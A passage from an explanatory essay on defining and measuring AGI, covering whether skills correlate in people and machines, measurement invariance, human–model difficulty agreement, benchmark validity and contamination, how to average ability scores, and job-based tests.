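| Fails | Holds | Predictions about similar untested tasks, for machines only | No | What machines' scores have in common; learning or task lists with a separate human standard for each task; paid work |
| Fails | Fails | Claims about the tested tasks | No | Task lists and paid work |

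If skills correlate in both people and machines, a good average score supports a prediction about similar, untested tasks. For people, "human-level" then describes a single level, because someone near the average on one test will usually be near it on the others. A machine might still have no single level. Even if machines that are better at algebra also have better memories, they could all beat most people at algebra and forget everything overnight. If machines' strengths were in the same proportions as people's, the main definitions of AGI would all work and mostly agree, because a system that passed a broad set of tests would usually also learn quickly and do most jobs well.

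If skills are correlated only in people, a machine's average score describes only the tasks it did. The machine can be above the human level on one test and below it on another, so it has no single overall level. Under Gignac and Szodorai's definition, such machines would lack AGI however capable they were, because their scores on different tests would not be correlated. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities would still describe what an educated adult can do, so a system could qualify by passing all ten. But examiners could no longer judge a whole ability from a few tests, because scores on those tests might be correlated only in people. Chollet's measure would need similar care, since a system that learns games quickly might learn languages slowly.

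Suppose instead that people are all like the violinist with average test scores, while machines that are good at one thing are good at most things. An average would then predict how a machine does on new tasks, provided that the correlations came from machines, but there would be no single human level to compare it with. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that "human level" is already vague, because AI companies' definitions could refer to the best person at each task, a person picked at random, an average, or all of humanity. An average person is a recognisable standard if most people are all-rounders, but otherwise few people would have the median score on every task. A definition could set a separate human standard for each task or, like Gignac and Szodorai's, ignore human levels.

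If skills correlate in neither people nor machines, AGI can only mean success on a list of tasks or jobs. An average score can still be informative if the tasks tested are a random sample of the work. Suppose a company receives a million customer questions a year, tries a system on 400 of them picked at random, and finds that it answers 80% correctly. The system's true accuracy on the million questions is very probably between 76% and 84%, whether or not its skills correlate. But the result applies only to those questions. If skills did correlate, it could also support a guess about how well the system would do different work.

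The main definitions of AGI disagree about today's systems. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied several of them to the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, human abilities or learning efficiency did not, and the definition based on paid work was inconclusive without evidence that the systems replace workers. One author chose and scored the definitions, so this is an illustration rather than a finding. Still, the definitions would rarely disagree if AI systems were all-rounders by human standards.

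### A memory test that changes its meaning

Even strong correlations in both groups would not make a machine's score comparable with a person's. The test also has to measure the same thing in the same way in both groups, a condition called measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain it with an equation for the score on one test:

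score = α + λ × ability + error.

If ability is measured in standard deviations from the average, α is the expected score of someone with average ability, and λ is the rise in expected score for each extra standard deviation. The test is invariant if test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of each possible score, whichever group they belong to. So α, λ and the spread of errors must be the same for people and machines if the test is to be invariant between them.

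Memory span shows what happens when the equation that links scores to ability in people doesn't hold for AI. Suppose that people can repeat 7 digits on average, and one more for every standard deviation of memory ability. A woman who repeats 9 digits is about two standard deviations above average, allowing for error, and because abilities correlate in people, she probably reasons better than average too. A language model whose context window holds hundreds of thousands of words may be able to repeat 1,000 digits, because the whole list is still in the window. The human equation would put its memory 993 standard deviations above the average person's, yet it may retain nothing of the list in its next session. Any model with ample room for the list could do as well, so the test would hardly distinguish between such models, and λ, the change in score per standard deviation of ability, would be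 close to zero. The equation can also fail for people with unusual training. It would put Steve Faloon, who learned to repeat 80 digits, 73 standard deviations above average, although his memory for letters stayed ordinary.

Sühr and colleagues compare such scores to the reading from a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of zero that the robot had died.

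Some comparisons need less than full invariance. If λ is the same in both groups but α is not, a ten-point gain in score still represents the same gain in ability for a person and a machine. But calling a machine's reasoning equal to an average adult's requires α to match as well. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore treats direct comparisons between groups as uninterpretable until researchers have shown this stronger invariance.

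The clearest failures so far come from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a study in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers also lacked the five-part structure seen in people's answers. These failures need not carry over to ability tests, because an algebra question has a right answer, which a model can't reach just by agreeing.

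Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones, which goes further than their argument requires. If a system translates a contract with fewer mistakes than a professional translator, we can say it did better on that contract without any theory of ability. Measurement invariance matters only when someone infers an ability from the result. Researchers can also recalibrate human questions using machines' answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a 2024 statistical model that estimated several skills at once for 155 people and about 70 AI systems. Such a model can describe people and machines with different strengths, but researchers still have to check that each question draws on the same skills in both.

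### Whether the same questions are hard for people and models

One such check is to compare which questions are hard for people and for models. We assume that a student who can solve the hardest problems in a textbook can also solve the easy ones. We can safely assume this of a model only if the order of problems from easiest to hardest is largely the same for it as for us.

The agreement varies widely. In *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024), a study of college algebra, estimates from people's answers correlated at 0.87 with estimates from GPT-3.5's answers and at 0.78 with those from GPT-4's. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.52 between human difficulty ratings for mathematics problems and models' failure rates on them. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) used questions from American school tests and found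 significant agreement mainly in reading and eighth-grade history. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no agreement on most of its question sets, though it compared models with various indirect measures of human difficulty.

If difficulty is normally distributed, a question that people find easier than about 84% of the others has about a 4% chance of being harder than average for models when the correlation between human and model difficulty is 0.87. At a correlation of 0.52, the chance is about 27%, so examiners can't safely skip the easy questions.

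*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 80% of human solvers of word puzzles found the words "loll" and "illicit", which both contain doubled consonants, while models missed each word about 98% of the time. The models also agreed more with one another about which puzzles were hard than any of them did with people, although the two comparisons used slightly different measures.

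Stronger models can fail to match human difficulty in the opposite direction, by solving problems that people find hard. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers found no single cause when they examined these puzzles. The model seemed better at producing candidate answers and choosing between them.

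Agreement between models and people might therefore shrink as models improve. In algebra, GPT-4 resembled people less than GPT-3.5 did. In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025), only the smallest model's performance correlated reliably with human difficulty, at 0.53. However, that study had 18 questions, so any correlation below about 0.47 would have been indistinguishable from chance. Strong models also make few mistakes, which leaves little variation to compare with people's.

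### What benchmarks measure

A test can fail to measure the intended ability even if nobody compares its scores with people's. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) assessed how well benchmark designers establish it. They searched more than 46,000 papers from leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark.

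About 78% of the papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 7% chose all their questions by random sampling. Another 12% used only material that happened to be available, so their average scores can't safely be generalized far beyond the questions tested.

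Bean and colleagues give an example from AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a high score would not show that a model can handle the same problems with awkward numbers. A student's score wouldn't show this either, but a teacher who knows the student can do long multiplication won't worry about it.

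The review measures how well designers justified their benchmarks. A poorly justified benchmark may still measure what its name suggests, and two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. Benchmark scores provide a more direct check. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they didn't.

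Desai and colleagues also hid some of the models' answers and tried to predict them, either from one ability per model or from a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Using separate abilities improved the AUC by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect real differences, though, since the improvement was 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they avoid refusing harmless ones.

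Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring method predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. One well-known test of social bias ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. In one example from that test, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly.

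Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of a general factor, which could hide smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge. Their capability benchmarks also covered only four broad subjects, and every task was a single exchange. Their results therefore show that two popular labels overlap, but they do not show that language models have only one ability.

### Training on the test

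A developer who trains a model on a benchmark's questions breaks measurement invariance between that model and others. In the equation, α rises for the questions in the training data while the model's ability stays the same. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions without memorising them, but has memorised the answers to a random 30%. It gets the memorised questions right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 30 + 42 = 72%. A model that can solve 65% and has memorised no answers will appear weaker, although it is more able.

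If a model has memorised a share m of the answers and could solve a share a of the questions anyway, memorisation raises its score by m × (1 − a). Memorising 30% of the answers adds 24 points for a model that can solve 20% of the questions, but only 3 points for one that can solve 90%. This memorisation, which researchers call contamination, helps weak models most and makes weak and strong models look more alike. If some developers' models have memorised many benchmarks and others none, it can also create positive correlations between benchmarks that have nothing else in common.

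Examiners can estimate the gain by testing the model on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. In the example, its score would drop from 72% to 60%. Reusing material makes the problem more likely, and Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed took questions from human exams or earlier benchmarks.

Testing a model on new questions can't show whether its developer trained it on thousands of similar problems, as may have happened with the ARC puzzles. Whether such training counts as cheating depends on what the score is used to claim. A model that has practised tax questions until it can answer any new one is good at tax questions, but its score isn't evidence of ability at other things.

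### How to add up ten abilities

Even valid tests would leave open how to combine their scores. GPT-5's 57% is the arithmetic mean of its scores on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of those scores, is 0 because GPT-5 scored 0 on long-term memory storage.

Using the arithmetic mean assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. If GPT-5 lost all its marks in mathematics and gained full marks in memory storage, its average would still be 57%. This assumption seldom matters much for people. Someone who scores 50% on five abilities and 64% on the other five has an arithmetic mean of 57% and a geometric mean of 56.6%. People's profiles are more likely to look like this than like GPT-5's because their abilities correlate. For a machine with very uneven abilities, the choice of mean can determine the result.

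The number of questions on each subject can also decide the result, even if no one chose a rule for weighting the subjects. According to Sühr and colleagues, the popular benchmark MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that gets 90% in law and 50% in chemistry would average 84% over those questions, while a model with the opposite scores would average 56%. If the two subjects counted equally, both models would get 70%.

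Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter rule that penalises unevenness. It uses a family of averages:

M(p) = (the arithmetic mean of all the sᵖ)^(1/p),

where s is the score on one ability. At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which depends heavily on the lowest scores. Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) over every p from −1 to 1:

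coherence = ½ × the area under M(p) between p = −1 and p = 1.

He used the version of GPT-5's profile that adds up to 58%.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

The geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% here, not 0, because Fourati replaced the zero with a millionth of full marks to avoid dividing by zero. The results depend too much on the replacement value. With 1% of full marks instead, the geometric mean would be 39% and the coherence score about 36%, even though the tests are far too coarse to distinguish 1% from zero.

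The coherence score can also jump when a single weakness improves. Fourati considers a future model with GPT-5's profile except for a score of 30% in memory storage. By his formula, coherence would rise from 24% to about 55%, while the arithmetic mean would rise by only three points. The jump in coherence is reasonable if the lack of memory impairs nearly everything the system does, but it greatly exaggerates the improvement if the lack of memory impairs only a few tasks.

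The result of a strict rule also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati calculates that the geometric mean of the five skills within it is 5%, because one of them was zero. Nearly everyone would also get zero on something in a long enough list, so a strict rule needs a separate argument that each item is essential.

Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the 24% his measure gives than to the arithmetic mean of 58%. This is weak support because the scores depend on how hard the test's designers made the puzzles, and an easier set would have produced scores closer to the arithmetic mean.

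A better way to choose a rule is to ask how many abilities a typical task combines. Imagine that each of GPT-5's scores is its chance of coping with whatever a task demands of that ability, and that a task fails if any demand is too much. Using the 57% profile, and assuming that the chances are independent, its success rate would be:

| Abilities that each task requires, picked at random | Tasks completed |
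|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 17% |
| All 10 | 0% |

The arithmetic mean is right for tasks that each need one ability, and the geometric mean is right for tasks that need every ability, because it gives zero when any ability is missing. Most real work is probably somewhere in between, and tools that make up for a weak ability complicate the choice further. Researchers could justify a rule for combining scores by collecting tasks from the work they care about, recording which abilities each one requires, and checking which rule best predicts a system's success.

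### Profiles and tests of learning

Reporting all ten scores avoids having to choose how to average them. A hospital that needs a system to remember patients from one week to the next would learn more from GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage than from its average of 57%. Bean and colleagues likewise recommend measuring the parts of a composite ability separately.

But a profile's usefulness depends on how accurate its labels are. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that separate bars for "knowledge" and "reasoning" may show the same thing twice, or may partly reflect how each test was scored. Percentages from tests of different difficulty are also hard to compare, and a profile covers only the abilities that someone thought to test.

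Chollet proposes testing how a system learns new tasks, which makes memorised answers much less useful and doesn't assume that existing skills are correlated. But a few kinds of task, such as the ARC games, can represent all the others only if systems that learn one kind quickly also tend to learn the others quickly. Tests of learning also leave out much of what a buyer wants to know, since a system that can already apply tax law doesn't need to learn it quickly.

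### Rating tasks by what they demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly from what the question demands. They rate each question on 18 scales, mostly from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how much work it involves, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. Unusual questions are harder because a model may have memorised familiar ones. Longer questions are harder because they allow more mistakes. For example, a model that gets 95% of simple sums right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time.

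Next, they give a model thousands of rated questions. To measure its knowledge of natural science, for example, they take the questions whose demand for that knowledge is at least as high as every other demand, and plot the model's success rate at each level of demand. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If a question demands level 4 on one scale and a model's ability there is only 2, the model will probably fail, even if it meets all the question's other demands.

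Unlike a general factor, these abilities do not depend on which other models took the test, and adding harder questions should change them very little. They can also reveal a weakness that every model shares, which factor analysis can't do. The ratings are cheap, because GPT-4o produced them for all 16,108 questions. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings that five people agreed on.

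Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple program to predict whether each of 15 models would answer a question correctly, using the question's ratings and a measure of how easily its answer could be guessed. The average AUC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for entirely new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. Using only a model's average score would give an AUC of 0.5, because every question would get the same prediction. A language model trained to predict from the questions' wording did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but worse on new tasks (0.79) and much worse on new benchmarks.

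Demand ratings are thus among the best-tested ways to predict performance on new tasks from performance on known ones without assuming that a machine's skills correlate as people's do. They still assume that questions with the same ratings are about equally hard for a given model. That assumption can fail with words such as "loll" and "illicit", because no scale covers doubled consonants. The drop to 0.75 shows that the ratings also miss other things that matter.

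The evidence also covers only text questions and models up to OpenAI's o1, which answered 84% of the questions correctly. Predictions for reasoning models like o1 worsened most on new benchmarks, which Zhou and colleagues attribute partly to a shortage of very hard questions. Today's systems are much stronger and use tools to do long tasks, so the method needs harder questions and probably new scales. Choosing the scales also requires judgment. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed uninformative about AI, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give each a tenth of the marks.

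### The case for one number

A single score is still useful for choosing between systems. A company buying one model for all its staff has to rank the candidates, and if it compares them on 18 separate scores, it will still weight those scores, perhaps without noticing. A published average at least makes the weights visible, and it stops each developer from advertising only the ability on which its own model leads.

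The correlations among models support this use. If benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.7, models' average scores on ten of them correlate at 0.82 with their scores on another. Desai and colleagues could not separate knowledge from reasoning, which also suggests that a single ranking loses little information on ordinary text benchmarks.

These arguments justify ranking similar models for similar work, but not treating the score as a measure of how far a model is from human intelligence, because the leading model may share a serious weakness with all the others. Publishing the lowest scores along with the average would require no extra testing and would alert buyers to any weakness the tests covered.

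### Definitions that need no correspondence

Someone who defines AGI by paid work can ignore most of these problems. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes an "Economic Turing Test" for it. As Fletcher and Khan describe it, an AI agent passes the test for a job if it does the work and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. AI becomes transformative when it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.

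This test doesn't require skill at accounting to predict skill at translation, in people or in machines, because an examiner can count each job separately. It also doesn't require measurement invariance, because it compares results rather than the abilities behind them. The examiner doesn't have to test every job. If she draws 100 at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its pay, and a system passes on 60 of them, then the system can probably do between 50% and 70% of all the work, weighted by pay. This holds even if none of the system's skills correlate.

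This test is hard to run because each trial has to cover the whole job. An examiner who replaces a year of accounting with an afternoon of sample questions again assumes that performance on some tasks predicts performance on the rest. A hiring decision is also imperfect evidence, because employers sometimes hire people who do the job badly. And the result applies only to the jobs in the draw, so it would be of little use in predicting how the system would perform in an occupation that doesn't exist yet.

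Money can also influence whether a system is judged to be AGI. Fletcher and Khan point out that a contract between companies that depends on whether AGI has arrived may reward them for delaying the announcement or keeping the definition vague. Aguilera Briones therefore recommends recording who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who verifies the result, and who may change the threshold. This check could be useful for any definition, but it is most important when the definition triggers payments.

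Members of the Santa Fe Institute's working group have a more basic objection to every test that divides intelligence into tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who helped to convene the group, said that cognitive scientists see intelligence as much broader than solving tasks. Her co-organiser added that open-ended activities driven by curiosity, such as art and science, are particularly hard to reduce to set problems. In April 2026, the Santa Fe Institute reported that the group planned to combine its conclusions in a position paper, though its members disagreed on some points.

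The objection is strong against benchmarks of set questions, because a scientist's most valuable contribution may be to notice a question that nobody has asked. It is weaker against tests based on paid work, since universities employ scientists partly to find such questions, and a full trial of the job would include finding them. According to the institute, cognitive scientists prefer comparative experiments to an overall definition of intelligence. Such an experiment could show that a child learns a new game from a playmate faster than an AI system does, without anyone having to decide whether either is generally intelligent.
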